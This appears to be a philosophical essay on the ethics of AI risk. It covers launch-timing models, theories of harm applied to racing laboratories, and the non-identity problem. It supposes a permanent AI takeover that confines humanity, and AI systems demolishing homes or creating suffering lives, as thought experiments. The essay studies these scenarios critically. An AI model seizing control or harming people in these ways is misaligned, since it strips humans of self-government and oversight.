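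Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. But if people now alive were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer, they could wait almost eleven years, and the risk would be about 6% instead of the 18.6% that remains after eight months. On the running example's scale, where survival is worth 10 on average, this raises the expected value of the future from about 8.1 to 9.4, a gain of more than ten times the value of endless stagnation.

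Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He has told readers that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more complex morality. He also points out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That seems true, but caring less about future people is different from not caring whether any will exist. The models assume the latter, and the calculation above shows how much their results depend on that assumption.

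Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets us read the risk as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill, instead of the probability that it kills everyone. On that reading, the first model favours a deal in which 97% of people die at once and the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, more than 40. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. Yet the original gamble, with its 97% chance that everyone dies, seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the deal leaves survivors who could rebuild.

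Bostrom replies that the model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the deal leaves people with very unequal lives, whereas the gamble treats everyone alike. Both differences are real, but in his first reply he concedes the main point, that a rise in average life expectancy does not by itself justify a launch. The same objection applies to the later models. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

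In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström says the world should not build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of its population, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also suspects that most ordinary people, if asked, wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but it points to a gap in the models, which measure people's well-being and largely ignore what they want.

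Bostrom has answered a similar complaint by saying that heart patients also make the final decision themselves, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever decides. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But the comparison with surgery is misleading in one respect, because a patient can refuse an operation, while nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone.

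Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry, and the modest one that a particular moral view would favour hurrying. Bostrom does say in his abstract that his analysis is restricted to such a view, and he says that it does not imply support for any particular policy. But he also presents the surgery comparison as the right way to think about superintelligence, without repeating the restriction each time, and that comparison is much easier to remember than the qualifications.

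### Longer lives by other means

The stagnation baseline assumes both that nobody builds advanced AI and that technology stays near today's level, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. A world without superintelligence could still improve medicine, perhaps with specialised AI, and every year this added to people's lives would make the gamble less attractive. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, the 97% threshold would fall to 86%, and with another 700 years it would fall to 50%.

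Bostrom accepts this. He says that if we became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of us could still expect to be alive. He also examines scenarios in which ordinary medicine reduces mortality to the level he expects after a successful launch of superintelligence. The best pauses are longer in these scenarios, but often not dramatically longer, because he still discounts the future and expects superintelligence to make life better as well as longer.

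Critics reply that he never estimates how likely such progress is, despite modelling safety research in great detail. This omission is serious because the figure of 40 years represents what happens without superintelligence, so it should average over all possible futures of medicine, including the optimistic ones. Even a 10% chance of living for another 700 years would raise the figure from 40 to 106. The threshold would still be above 92% if success brought 1,400 years, but if it brought only 60, no risk would be worth taking for the sake of longer life.

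Progress against ageing would also reduce the conflict between people now alive and later generations, because everyone would lose less by waiting. Bostrom has said that advances in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would be good ways to make longer delays worthwhile.

The models also leave out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Suppose such a future is as bad for people as 1,400 good years are good. With a 20% risk of extinction, launching the AI would then be a gain only if the chance of that future were below about 39%. Most people would want a much lower chance, which again suggests they are more averse to risk than the simple sum assumes.

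### For whom is stagnation worse?

An average over everyone alive hides large differences between people. Suppose success adds 20 years to each life. Someone with five years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 80% (1 − 5/25), while someone with 60 years left should refuse any risk above 25% (1 − 60/80). Bostrom concludes that the old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, strengthens the case for an early launch.

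It becomes much weaker if a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life, so that further years add little. The old then have little to gain from a launch, while the young have the most to lose if it fails. Bostrom suspects this idea appeals to us mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that life remains valuable after 70, but little evidence about the value of a thousandth year.

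Measured against the stagnation baseline, people alive today have better prospects with superintelligence if it would greatly extend their lives, nothing else would do so in time, and the risk of death is below the relevant threshold. This conclusion is strongest for people close to death. It can fail for young people if the gain is small, and for anyone who would rather keep an ordinary lifespan than risk it for a longer one.

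Even where the conclusion holds, it gives little guidance on how careful to be. On the running example's impersonal scale, survival is worth 10 on average and stagnation 0.1, so building AI beats never building it as long as the risk of extinction is below 99%. Both a reckless launch with a 90% risk and a careful one with a 2% risk pass that test. Choosing between launching now and launching in ten years requires comparing those two options with each other.

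## If another developer would have built it anyway, who does the harm?

If a laboratory delays launching a system for ten years, a rival may release much the same system next month, and the people who suffer from it then gain nothing from the delay. On the counterfactual account, a laboratory in this position seems to harm nobody by launching now, because nobody would have been better off had it waited. Philosophers knew of this problem long before AI, and many consider it one of the most serious that the account faces.

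### Two shooters and a basketball coach

Suppose X and Y shoot Z at the same moment, independently of each other, and either bullet would have killed him. *Plural harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) uses this case, adapted from Parfit, to illustrate overdetermination, in which each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Without X's shot, Y's bullet would still have killed Z, so X's shot did not make him worse off. The same reasoning applies to Y's shot. Applied to each shot separately, the counterfactual account therefore implies that neither harmed Z, even though he is dead.

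In preemption, one cause brings about a harm that a second cause would otherwise have brought about. If X shoots and kills Z, and Y was going to kill him a minute later, X's shot shortens Z's life by only a minute. The second cause can also be something the same person would have done. In a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher called Phil and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't been applying what he learned in anger management. The nearest world without the choking is much worse for Phil, so on the counterfactual account the choking did not harm him and even benefited him.

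Klocksiem's appeal to context might rescue the account here, if the natural alternative were sometimes that Knight leaves Phil alone. Immerman replies in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* that the story explicitly states what Knight would have done instead, and the choking still seems harmful.

LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh, who thinks that objections from special cases have limited force against a theory that works well elsewhere. That may be fair when the case involves a coach with an unusual approach to anger management. But when several companies are racing to build the same technology, it is normal for another company to be ready to cause the same harm if the first does not. A theory of harm that fails there is not much use for judging these companies.

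### Harm that several events do together

Parfit's solution was that X and Y harm Z together, because Z would have lived if both had acted differently. The philosopher Neil Feit developed this into a theory of plural harm, in which a group of events can harm someone even if no single event in the group does, just as pearls can form a circle although one pearl can't.

The group must not include bystanders. Z would also have lived if X had not fired, Y had not fired and a blackbird nearby had not sung, but the blackbird has done nothing to him. So the basic version of the theory has two conditions. A group of events harms a person if and only if

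1. the person would have been better off had none of the events occurred, and
2. no smaller part of the group also meets condition 1.

The two shots pass. Adding the blackbird breaks condition 2, because the shots alone already meet condition 1.

More than one group can meet both conditions. *A new principle of plural harm* (Jedenheim Edling, 2021) describes three people standing on a platform when the weight of any two is enough to kill a hundred miners. Each pair meets both conditions, but the trio does not, because it contains the pairs. Feit wants to count all three people as harming the miners together, so he lets harmful groups combine into larger harmful groups.

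Carlson and colleagues think this step is fatal because it implies that the same thing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person, which is impossible. Suppose a man with a terrible headache takes two painkillers. Either would have cured the headache, but together they also give him heartburn. Each pill harms him, since without it he would have had no headache and no heartburn. By Feit's rule, the two pills harm him together. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, which is worse than the heartburn, so by the matching rule for benefits the two pills also benefit him together.

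Returning to the basic version avoids the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose two people each inject Z with a substance that is harmless alone but deadly in combination with the other. Z would have lived if either injection had been left out, so each one counts as harming him individually. The pair therefore fails condition 2 and does not count as harming him, yet this seems a clear case of two people harming someone together.

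Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, raises a simpler objection. The counterfactual account was attractive because it treats harming as making a difference for the worse, but the pair of shots makes no difference either. If X and Y had not both fired, one of them still would have, and Z would still have died. The theory gets its result by comparing what happened with a more distant possibility, in which neither fires. Petersson would rather keep the idea that harming makes a difference and accept that nobody in the case harms Z. I find his diagnosis more convincing than his conclusion, since the remoteness of a world where neither man fires seems a poor reason to deny that they harmed Z.

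Knight's case is even harder for plural harm, because the dismemberment never happened and so cannot be grouped with the choking. Feit instead groups the choking with Knight's rage, since the rage makes it true that he would have dismembered Phil. Johansson and Risberg, as Jedenheim Edling reports, reply with a dilemma. If Knight would not have touched Phil without the rage, then the rage alone meets condition 1, and the choking is excluded from the group. If some further hostility would have made him attack anyway, then Phil would have been no better off without the choking and the rage. Adding the hostility to the group does not help, because the hostility alone then meets condition 1 and the choking is again excluded.

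In 2019, Johansson and Risberg examined several repairs of the counterfactual account and concluded that the problem keeps recurring. They took this as a sign that philosophers should abandon the account instead of modifying it further. Their own view, that harming someone means adversely affecting their well-being, implies that Knight harms Phil. However, it doesn't provide a test that is as easy to apply as the counterfactual one.

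### Causing harm and doing nothing

On a causal account, to harm someone is to cause them harm, even if something else would otherwise have caused it. If X's bullet killed Z while Y was still taking aim, X harmed Z and Y did not. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *Causal Accounts of Harming*, grant that such an account appears well equipped to handle the main problems of the counterfactual account.

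The result depends on which theory of causation is correct. If a cause had to make a difference to whether its effect occurred, neither of the simultaneous shooters would have caused Z's death. Zhou therefore assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that a cause need only affect how or when something happens. On his theory, each shot is a cause of Z's death, because two bullets produce a slightly different death from one. Petersson points out that this does not help the counterfactual account of harm, because a death from one bullet would have been no better for Z.

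A causal account also has to explain what makes the effect a harm. If Phil's injured throat is a harm only because he would have been better off without it, Knight can answer that without it Phil would have lost his limbs. Using the temporal or the non-comparative idea of a bad effect avoids this answer but brings in the problems of that idea, including the difficulty of applying a strict before-and-after comparison to death. Unruh accepts that one can harm someone either by making a difference to their harmed condition or by causally contributing to it.

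Immerman's "worse than nothing" account compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have been left in peace, so the choking harms Phil. The case of the two shooters is harder. If X had done nothing, Y would still have killed Z, so X's shot does not harm Z. Immerman accepts a similar result in a case where a gangster kills a politician whom a rival would otherwise have killed, and adds that a set of acts can be harmful when the victim would have been better off if none of the agents had done anything.

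This baseline goes wrong because it removes everything else the agent was doing. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (Johansson and Risberg, 2025) gives an example in which Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. If Alexander had done nothing to Brian, Brian would have avoided the kick and been better off, so the account implies that the song harmed him. Likewise, a company that released a dangerous system while giving hospitals a useful medical program would count as harming patients with the program.

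Johansson and Risberg had earlier objected to Immerman with a case in which Knight chokes Phil. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have walked into another building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. They still think that Knight harms Phil, but they now concede that denying this can be defended, because a process independent of Knight was already heading for the same result. A developer with determined rivals would describe its own situation the same way.

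### Which alternatives matter?

In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme thinks that the counterfactual account goes wrong by always comparing doing an act with not doing it. When Jill punches Jack, whom she would otherwise have shot, we can compare punching him with not punching him, or attacking him with not attacking him. Only the second comparison addresses the question that matters for Jack, which is whether his life is close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting.

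Thieme's procedure has three steps. The first is to list the outcomes that Jill, the agent, could bring about, which are leaving Jack alone, punching him and shooting him. The second is to group them by whether Jack fares more as he would in the best outcome or in the worst. Thieme groups the punch with the shooting because it disfigures Jack and ruins his career. The third is to ask which group the act belongs to. Punching Jack is a way of punching or shooting him, and he would have been better off had Jill done neither, so the punch harms him. The same procedure works when Al Capone shoots a man and blows him up at the same time. Either act alone would have killed the man, but the shooting is one way of killing him, so it harms him.

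In both cases the alternatives belong to one person. Thieme says in a note that the account so far covers only single agents, and leaves groups for later. In *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), he criticises the leading accounts for holding fixed what else an agent would freely choose to do. This seems right about Jill. Her punch should not count as a benefit just because she would otherwise have chosen to fire a gun, and a developer should not be able to excuse a bad release by saying that it had planned a worse one.

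One difficulty with this dividing line is that the verdict on an act can depend on how bad the agent's unused options are. Suppose an agent can leave someone with a welfare of 100, 40 or 0, and that similarity depends only on these totals. Then 40 is nearer the worst outcome than the best, so choosing it is a harm. If the agent gains a further option that would leave the person at −100, 40 is nearer the best outcome, so choosing it is a benefit, even though the agent hasn't taken the new option. Thieme also counts other similarities, such as whether a life gets worse over time, which would change some verdicts but wouldn't eliminate the dependence on unused options.

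### Three laboratories

Suppose laboratories A, B and C are each ready to release the same dangerous system. The risk that everyone dies is 0 if none of them releases it and 20% if one, two or all three do. If all three release it, they create the whole risk together, but no single laboratory's release adds to it. If the disaster then happens, it would still have happened had any one of them held back. The table also covers a case in which the three agree to hold back, B and C keep their word, and A releases the system anyway.

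| Account | One of three releases | The three releases together | A's release in breach of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm | Covers single events only | Harm |
| Plural harm | No harm by itself | Harm | Harm |
| Causal | Harm, if that copy helped cause the disaster | Harm | Harm |
| Worse than nothing | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Question-centred | Neutral, since the laboratory cannot change the outcome | Harm, if the account extends to groups | Harm |

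The accounts disagree about whether a single laboratory in a race does harm, but they agree that a laboratory does harm if it breaks an agreement to hold back. Once B and C are holding back, A's release raises the risk from zero to 20%, and A can no longer say that the disaster was coming anyway. Refusing to sign can matter just as much, because when B and C will hold back only if A does, A's refusal brings about all three releases.

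An agreement between only two of the laboratories would leave the risk at 20%. On the counterfactual account, they would therefore have no harm-based reason to make one. On the causal account, they would at least avoid being among those who killed everyone, which matters morally but does not help the victims. Petersson's objection also no longer applies once all three have a working agreement. His shooters act independently, so if they had not both fired, one of them still would have. Laboratories that each hold back only if the others do are more like accomplices, whose acts depend on each other, and such a group can make a difference.

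Suppose laboratory A releases its system first, and B and C then shelve their copies. Feit could group A's release with the rivals' preparations, since those preparations made A replaceable. But if A released only because it feared being beaten, it would have waited had the rivals not prepared, so the preparations alone meet condition 1 and A's release is excluded from the group. This implies that B and C harmed everyone, though they released nothing, and that A did not.

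Jedenheim Edling's revision avoids this. It replaces condition 2 with the requirement that no event in the group would have left the victims better off if it had occurred without the others. A's release alone would have caused the disaster, and so would either rival's preparations alone, because that rival would then have released its copy, so all of these events stay in the group. But the revision still allows harmful groups to combine, so the painkiller example is an objection to it as well.

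### Replaceable, or better than the replacement?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues this way in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is not realistic. If one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would rather slow those countries down by denying them chips, which would give democracies time to build more carefully.

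In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less.

These arguments support different claims. If a company's restraint would change nothing, the company may be able to say that it does no harm. The calculated bet is meant to show that taking part is justified because the alternative is worse. Someone can believe that and still admit that the work does harm, just as a rescuer can be right to break a person's arm to save them.

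A developer can claim that its release does no harm only if a rival is almost certain to release at almost the same time. Suppose B and C are each independently 90% likely to release. The chance that neither does is 1%, so A's release adds 1% of 20%, or 0.2 percentage points, to the risk. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an expected 16 million deaths. If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year, a release six months later would carry a risk of about 19% instead of 20%, though we would have to weigh that reduction against the ordinary deaths that better medicine might have prevented in those months. A laboratory's own progress may also be one of the reasons its rivals are hurrying, in which case it has helped to make their releases likely.

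A company may act wrongly even if it harms nobody. Immerman describes a driver who finds a stranded motorist freezing to death and demands an enormous sum to take them to safety. The driver benefits the motorist but still behaves badly. On Immerman's view, someone who lets a child drown out of indifference only fails to benefit the child, but this is far worse than harming a stranger by stepping on their foot. Petersson likewise thinks that we can hold people responsible for acts that harm nobody.

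A developer's claim to be justified depends on different facts. Suppose a careful company's system carries a 15% risk of killing everyone and a careless rival's carries 20%. If the careful company takes the rival's place, the risk falls from 20% to 15%. If both release their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.80), higher than if the rival had released its system alone. So the careful company has to displace its rival or make it safer, not just be safer itself.

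The two claims are also hard to reconcile. If the rival's system would be exactly the same, the company may add no risk, but it cannot justify building the system by saying the rival's would be worse. If the company's care affects the outcome, the company is not fully replaceable, and any carelessness on its part would affect the outcome too.

Critics have attacked the bet. Signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and object that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

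This mainly challenges the justification for participating. Some company safety frameworks now allow precautions to depend on what rivals do, and a company that relies on this gives up part of the advantage that was supposed to make its participation worthwhile. Anthropic could answer that pausing alone would only give the lead to a worse developer. That might be true, but supporting it requires evidence about how rivals would respond, and every company that thinks itself more responsible than its rivals could give the same answer.

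### When another disaster is waiting

The same problem arises when the deaths would otherwise have come from something besides another AI developer, such as an engineered pandemic. Suppose AI kills everyone a year before the pandemic would have. On the counterfactual account, the AI disaster harms someone by only the one year of life they lose, even if they could have expected another 40 without either disaster.

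For an individual, being killed can be a minor harm, or even a benefit, if it prevents a worse death. Feit imagines a man who is about to drink a poisoned Coke when an electrical discharge from the drinks machine kills him painlessly. Feit sees good reason to call the discharge a benefit, since it spares the man an unpleasant death. It is much harder to believe that the end of humanity is a minor harm because something else would soon have caused it anyway. On a causal account, we can say that AI killed these people, but we still need a way to measure how much they lost.

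The philosopher Fred Feldman discusses a similar case, in which a young soldier dies just before something else would have killed him. Feldman thinks the real tragedy is that the soldier "died so young", not that he died at that exact moment, and Thieme quotes him with approval. We can say the same of humanity. If AI ended it a year before a pandemic would have, most of the loss would be that humanity ended so early, and only a little would be that AI ended it instead of the pandemic.

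We usually don't know whether another disaster would happen anyway, so we have to use probabilities. If people die at a constant rate that gives them 40 more years on average, an additional 1% annual risk of some other global catastrophe reduces this to about 29 years (1/(0.025 + 0.01)). Each person would then lose about 29 years on average in an AI disaster today.

The same overlap affects the value of prevention. Suppose AI and a pandemic each have an independent 20% chance of killing everyone this century. The combined risk is 36%. Preventing only the AI disaster reduces this to 20%, a gain of 16 points, and preventing only the pandemic gains the same. Preventing both gains 36 points, 4 more than the sum of the separate gains. Those 4 points are the chance that both disasters would otherwise have happened, in which case people would still have died from one if only the other had been prevented.

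## Can AI harm people who would not have existed without it?

A person who dies in an AI disaster next year is already alive, so we can ask how much longer they would otherwise have lived. We can't ask this about most people who will live under advanced AI, because they will be born after it arrives, and if it had never arrived, other people would have been born instead. Parfit examined this difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised in July 2024, still ranks it among the most challenging problems in population ethics.

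### How a policy decides who is born

In one of Parfit's cases, a community chooses the riskier of two energy policies. The policy makes life a little better for the next century, but it involves burying nuclear waste that an earthquake might release in the distant future. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. The policy seems to have plainly harmed them, yet it is hard to see how it made them worse off. As in Parfit's depletion case, the choice affected who was born. The people who died would never have existed without the risky policy, and their lives, though short, were worth living.

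The argument depends on the claim that small changes can affect who is conceived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a split second's delay would probably mean that a different sperm fertilised the egg. Parfit asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.

Advanced AI would disturb daily life at least as much as railways did. Suppose, very generously, that half of the first generation born after it arrives would have been born anyway. If people pair off at random, a quarter of second-generation children will have two parents who would both have existed anyway. If half of those couples would also have conceived the same child, 12.5% of the second generation would have been born anyway. The same calculation gives 0.8% for the third generation (0.125 × 0.125 × 0.5).

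Nadia is a hypothetical person born into the confined future a century after AI systems took control. She is healthy, she will live longer than people do today, and her life is well worth living. On the counterfactual account, the takeover has not harmed her, because she would not have existed without it. It has not harmed her on the temporal account either, because there was no earlier time at which she was better off. On both accounts, the takeover harms no one new after the last people whose existence did not depend on it have died, even though the loss of control is permanent.

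This applies only to the takeover itself. If AI systems demolish Nadia's home town when she is forty, they leave her worse off than she was before and than she would otherwise have been, so both accounts can count that as a harm.

### Five premises and a pill

The philosopher David Boonin sets out the problem with a simpler case. Wilma can conceive now and have a daughter, Pebbles, who will be blind. Or she can take a pill every day for two months and then have a sighted son, Rocks. She finds the pill inconvenient and conceives now. Most people think this is wrong, but five plausible premises, which Risberg (2022), in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living*, quotes from Boonin's earlier book, imply that it isn't. In slightly different words, they are:

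1. Conceiving now does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been.
2. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Conceiving now harms nobody else.
4. An act that harms nobody wrongs nobody.
5. An act that wrongs nobody is not wrong.

The third premise is doubtful for an AI takeover, because people alive at the time lose control they used to have. The philosopher David Heyd makes a similar point about someone who buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. Burying the glass may not make things worse for that child, who might not have existed otherwise, but it can make things worse for a neighbour's child. So a takeover can be wrong because of what it does to people who are already alive. But this gives Nadia no complaint of her own. Anyone who thinks she has one needs to reject the second premise or the fourth.

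### Harm as a bad state

Seana Shiffrin rejects the second premise. She imagines a gold bar falling from the sky as a gift and hitting someone on the head. The gold more than makes up for the injury, but she thinks the person is still harmed. On her account, as Rabenberg presents it, a harm is a condition that clashes badly with a person's will or is severely cut off from it.

On this account, Nadia may be harmed if she longs to settle a planet that the AI systems have closed off, but not if she has grown up without that wish. AI systems could therefore avoid harming people by shaping what they want. Rabenberg describes a similar case, in which a brain injury leaves a genius with average intelligence and average wishes. Nothing clashes with the genius's will, but the injury was surely a harm. He also asks about breaking the arm of a man so depressed that he no longer wants anything.

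Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, starts from what happens to people's bodies and not from their will. In her version of the nuclear case, babies are born deformed, acid rain burns children, and adults die young of cancer. She thinks causing such things clearly harms people, even if they would not otherwise have existed. Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, adds mental and physical discomfort and disability to the list. If she has to define a bad state, she is willing to say that it falls short, in some respect, of the health that is usual for the person's species. The baseline in her account is therefore a standard of health, not an alternative course of history.

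Nadia easily meets that standard. The account would count anyone the takeover left sick or in pain as harmed, but the missing 95% of resources does not put Nadia in a bad state. To count her as harmed, we would have to add living under permanent AI control to the list of bad states.

### When can benefits justify the harm?

A surgeon who removes an appendix causes pain and injures the patient's body, so on Harman's account the surgeon harms the patient. The operation is still right because it prevents something worse. Harman thinks extra benefits justify harm much less easily than preventing a worse harm does. If the harmed person would not otherwise have existed, the good things in their life cannot justify the harm at all when someone else would have enjoyed similar benefits without being harmed. Wilma can't defend herself by pointing out that Pebbles enjoys life, because Rocks would have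 enjoyed life too.

Parfit compared two women. One will have a deaf child unless she waits two months to conceive, and the other will have a deaf child whenever she conceives. If deafness is a harm, both harm their children equally, but the woman who could have waited seems to act worse. Parfit concluded that her act is wrong because she had a better alternative, not because of the harm. Harman replies that harm never fully explains why an act is wrong, since we always have to ask whether something justified the harm.

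The reply is fair, but it means that anyone who uses this account still needs a baseline to decide whether a harm was justified. Suppose the takeover leaves millions of people in the confined future with a painful disease. If the alternative was safer AI and a larger, healthier population, other people would have had similar benefits without the disease, so the good lives of the sick don't justify the harm. If the alternative was stagnation, far fewer people would have lived. Harman calls such cases hard, because the benefits then count in favour of acting, and whether they are enough depends on how bad the disease is.

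For most large policies, nobody knows which option would lead to more people. Harman argues that there is then a roughly even chance that acting is wrong, so the agent should refrain. This argument works for a lax waste policy with a safe alternative. It is less helpful for AI, because refraining may also leave future people with diseases that AI could have cured.

### Too many harms and too few

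On non-comparative accounts, far too much can count as harm. Harman assumes that an act causes any event that would not have happened without it. On that assumption, the takeover that led to Nadia's birth also caused her toothache, and so harmed her. The inventors of the railway harmed nearly everyone alive today in the same way. Harman accepts something close to this, since she holds that parents harm every child they have, though usually with good justification. But if every large decision harms everybody born after it, we learn very little from knowing that an AI launch harms future people. We have to compare how serious the harms are under each option.

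Partial improvements raise a further difficulty. Gardner (2015), in *A Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a surgeon who operates on a blind man and leaves him with dim vision. Dim vision is probably a disability, so the surgeon seems to have harmed him. Harman can answer that the surgeon did not cause a bad state, but only prevented a worse one. Rabenberg gives a case where this answer fails. Someone has lost an arm, and a magician gives them a new one that hurts when they raise it and often falls asleep. The magician caused a new state, having a mediocre arm, but giving someone an arm is hardly harming them. AI medicine that cured paralysis but left patients with mild pain would raise the same problem.

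Death is also a problem for Harman's account. Gardner notes that a dead person doesn't seem to be in any state, and suggests that Harman could instead call death a bad state of affairs for the person, whether or not they are in it. But we still have to explain why death is bad, and the usual explanation is that the person would otherwise have had more good years, which is the counterfactual comparison again. In her earlier paper, Harman compares an early death with a normal human lifespan. But that comparison doesn't explain why it would be bad for a healthy woman of 95 to be killed by AI systems when she would have lived to 1,000, because she has already had a normal lifespan.

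The word "normal" becomes harder to apply once technology can change what people are like. Gardner imagines a row of embryos ranging from fully human to fully goat. Somewhere in the middle, either no species' standard applies, or two almost identical embryos fall under different standards, so creating one is a harm and creating the other is not. Heavily modified descendants of humans could be just as hard to classify.

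Other philosophers replace the list of bad states with a threshold, such as a normal quality of life or a decent minimum. The dispute over baselines then becomes a dispute over where to put the threshold. If it is today's average, few people in the confined future fall below it. If it is life in the best feasible future, nearly everyone who has ever lived has been harmed. A separate threshold for self-government would count Nadia as harmed, but probably also most people who ever lived under a king.

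### Keeping the person, removing the harm

Gardner agrees that an act can harm someone who would not have existed without it, but she defines harm by a comparison rather than a list of bad states. In her example, Barbara deliberately picks an embryo with a gene for poor health during in vitro fertilisation. The child, Billy, has a life worth living and would not have existed if Barbara had chosen differently. Gardner compares his life with a world in which he exists without poor health, perhaps because gene therapy cured him after birth, whereas critics compare it with the world without Barbara's choice. Billy is better off in the world Gardner imagines, so his poor health counts as a harm under her definition.

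This is the existence account of harming. An event harms someone if and only if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for them. A state of affairs is a harm for someone if and only if

1. it essentially involves a condition in which they can be intrinsically better or worse off, and
2. if they existed and the state of affairs did not obtain, they would be better off in that respect.

Gardner points out that we already judge diseases in this way. When we ask how bad cystic fibrosis is for someone, we imagine their life without it, even though they would never have been born if their parents had not conceived a child with the disease. Her account also gives the right result for the man with dim vision, because without dim vision he would still be blind.

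If self-government is part of well-being, the takeover harms Nadia too. She would have been better off in that respect if she had existed without permanent AI control, perhaps because the AI systems gave it up. She can have this complaint even if her life is good.

The account counts a great many things as harms, and may also imply that our lack of telekinesis or of a 200-year lifespan harms us. Gardner accepts this, but adds that the reason against causing a harm is weaker the more the world would have to change for the harm not to occur. Blindness is nearly unavoidable for a blind mole-rat, so there is little reason against breeding one. The same principle explains why Barbara's choice seems less bad than making an existing fetus unhealthy by taking a drug during pregnancy.

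The principle awkwardly implies that, other things being equal, there is less reason to avoid an unbreakable AI takeover than a fragile one, because the more firmly AI systems hold power, the more the world would have to change for Nadia to live without their control. Gardner says other features, such as the size of the harm, may also affect the strength of the reason, and a defender of the principle would need to rely on them here.

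### Should we accept the conclusion?

Boonin (2019) replies in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem* that even if Wilma harms Pebbles in Gardner's sense, she does not necessarily wrong her. If Pebbles were born sighted and Wilma then blinded her, Pebbles would have good reason to resent it and to wish it had never happened. But if Pebbles was born blind and enjoys her life, she can hardly wish that Wilma had waited.

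Harman answers this kind of argument with the case of a man whose years in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding of life so much that his life went better overall. He doesn't regret having been imprisoned, but the Nazis still wronged him, so a victim can have a complaint about something they don't regret. However, the prisoner existed and was free before the Nazis imprisoned him, whereas Nadia never had the freedom she lacks.

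Nadia's case is closer to Gregory Kavka's, in which a couple agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. A popular explanation of why the couple act wrongly is that everyone has a right not to be enslaved, whatever the effect on their well-being. Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive such a right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a couple who are slaves themselves and whose child will inevitably be one too. They don't seem to act wrongly by having the child, even though its right is equally violated.

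Exploitation may explain the difference, because the couple with the contract profit unfairly from the child's condition. In the confined future, a developer who grew rich by building the system would resemble that couple. Nadia's parents would resemble the enslaved couple, because they had no freer world to offer her.

Boonin accepts that Wilma does nothing wrong. He suggests that we are used to cases in which low well-being means someone has been made worse off, and that we carry this assumption over to cases where it doesn't hold. An objection in the encyclopedia is that people who fully understand the distinction still condemn depletion.

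Risberg raises a more serious problem. Suppose Wilma now conceives a child, Dora, who will suffer so much that her life is not worth living. If Dora had never existed, she would have had no level of well-being, not even zero. So Wilma has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and the five premises imply that creating Dora is not wrong either. They also imply that an AI system would do nothing wrong by filling a planet with people in agony, provided it harmed nobody else.

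Boonin suggests an exception for acts that give someone a life not worth living when that person would otherwise have had no such life. Risberg responds with a case in which Wilma would otherwise have conceived Dora an hour later. Dora would then have suffered just as much, so the exception doesn't apply. The same difficulty arises in the case of the rival laboratory that is about to release an identical system.

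### Does extinction harm the unborn?

We could escape Risberg's problem by giving people who never exist a well-being of zero. Dora would then have been better off not existing. But Rocks would have been better off existing, so Wilma would have harmed him by having Pebbles instead. An AI disaster that killed everyone would likewise harm every happy person who might have lived afterwards, and every couple who decided against another child would harm the child they might have had. Most philosophers think this is absurd, because nobody is there to be harmed.

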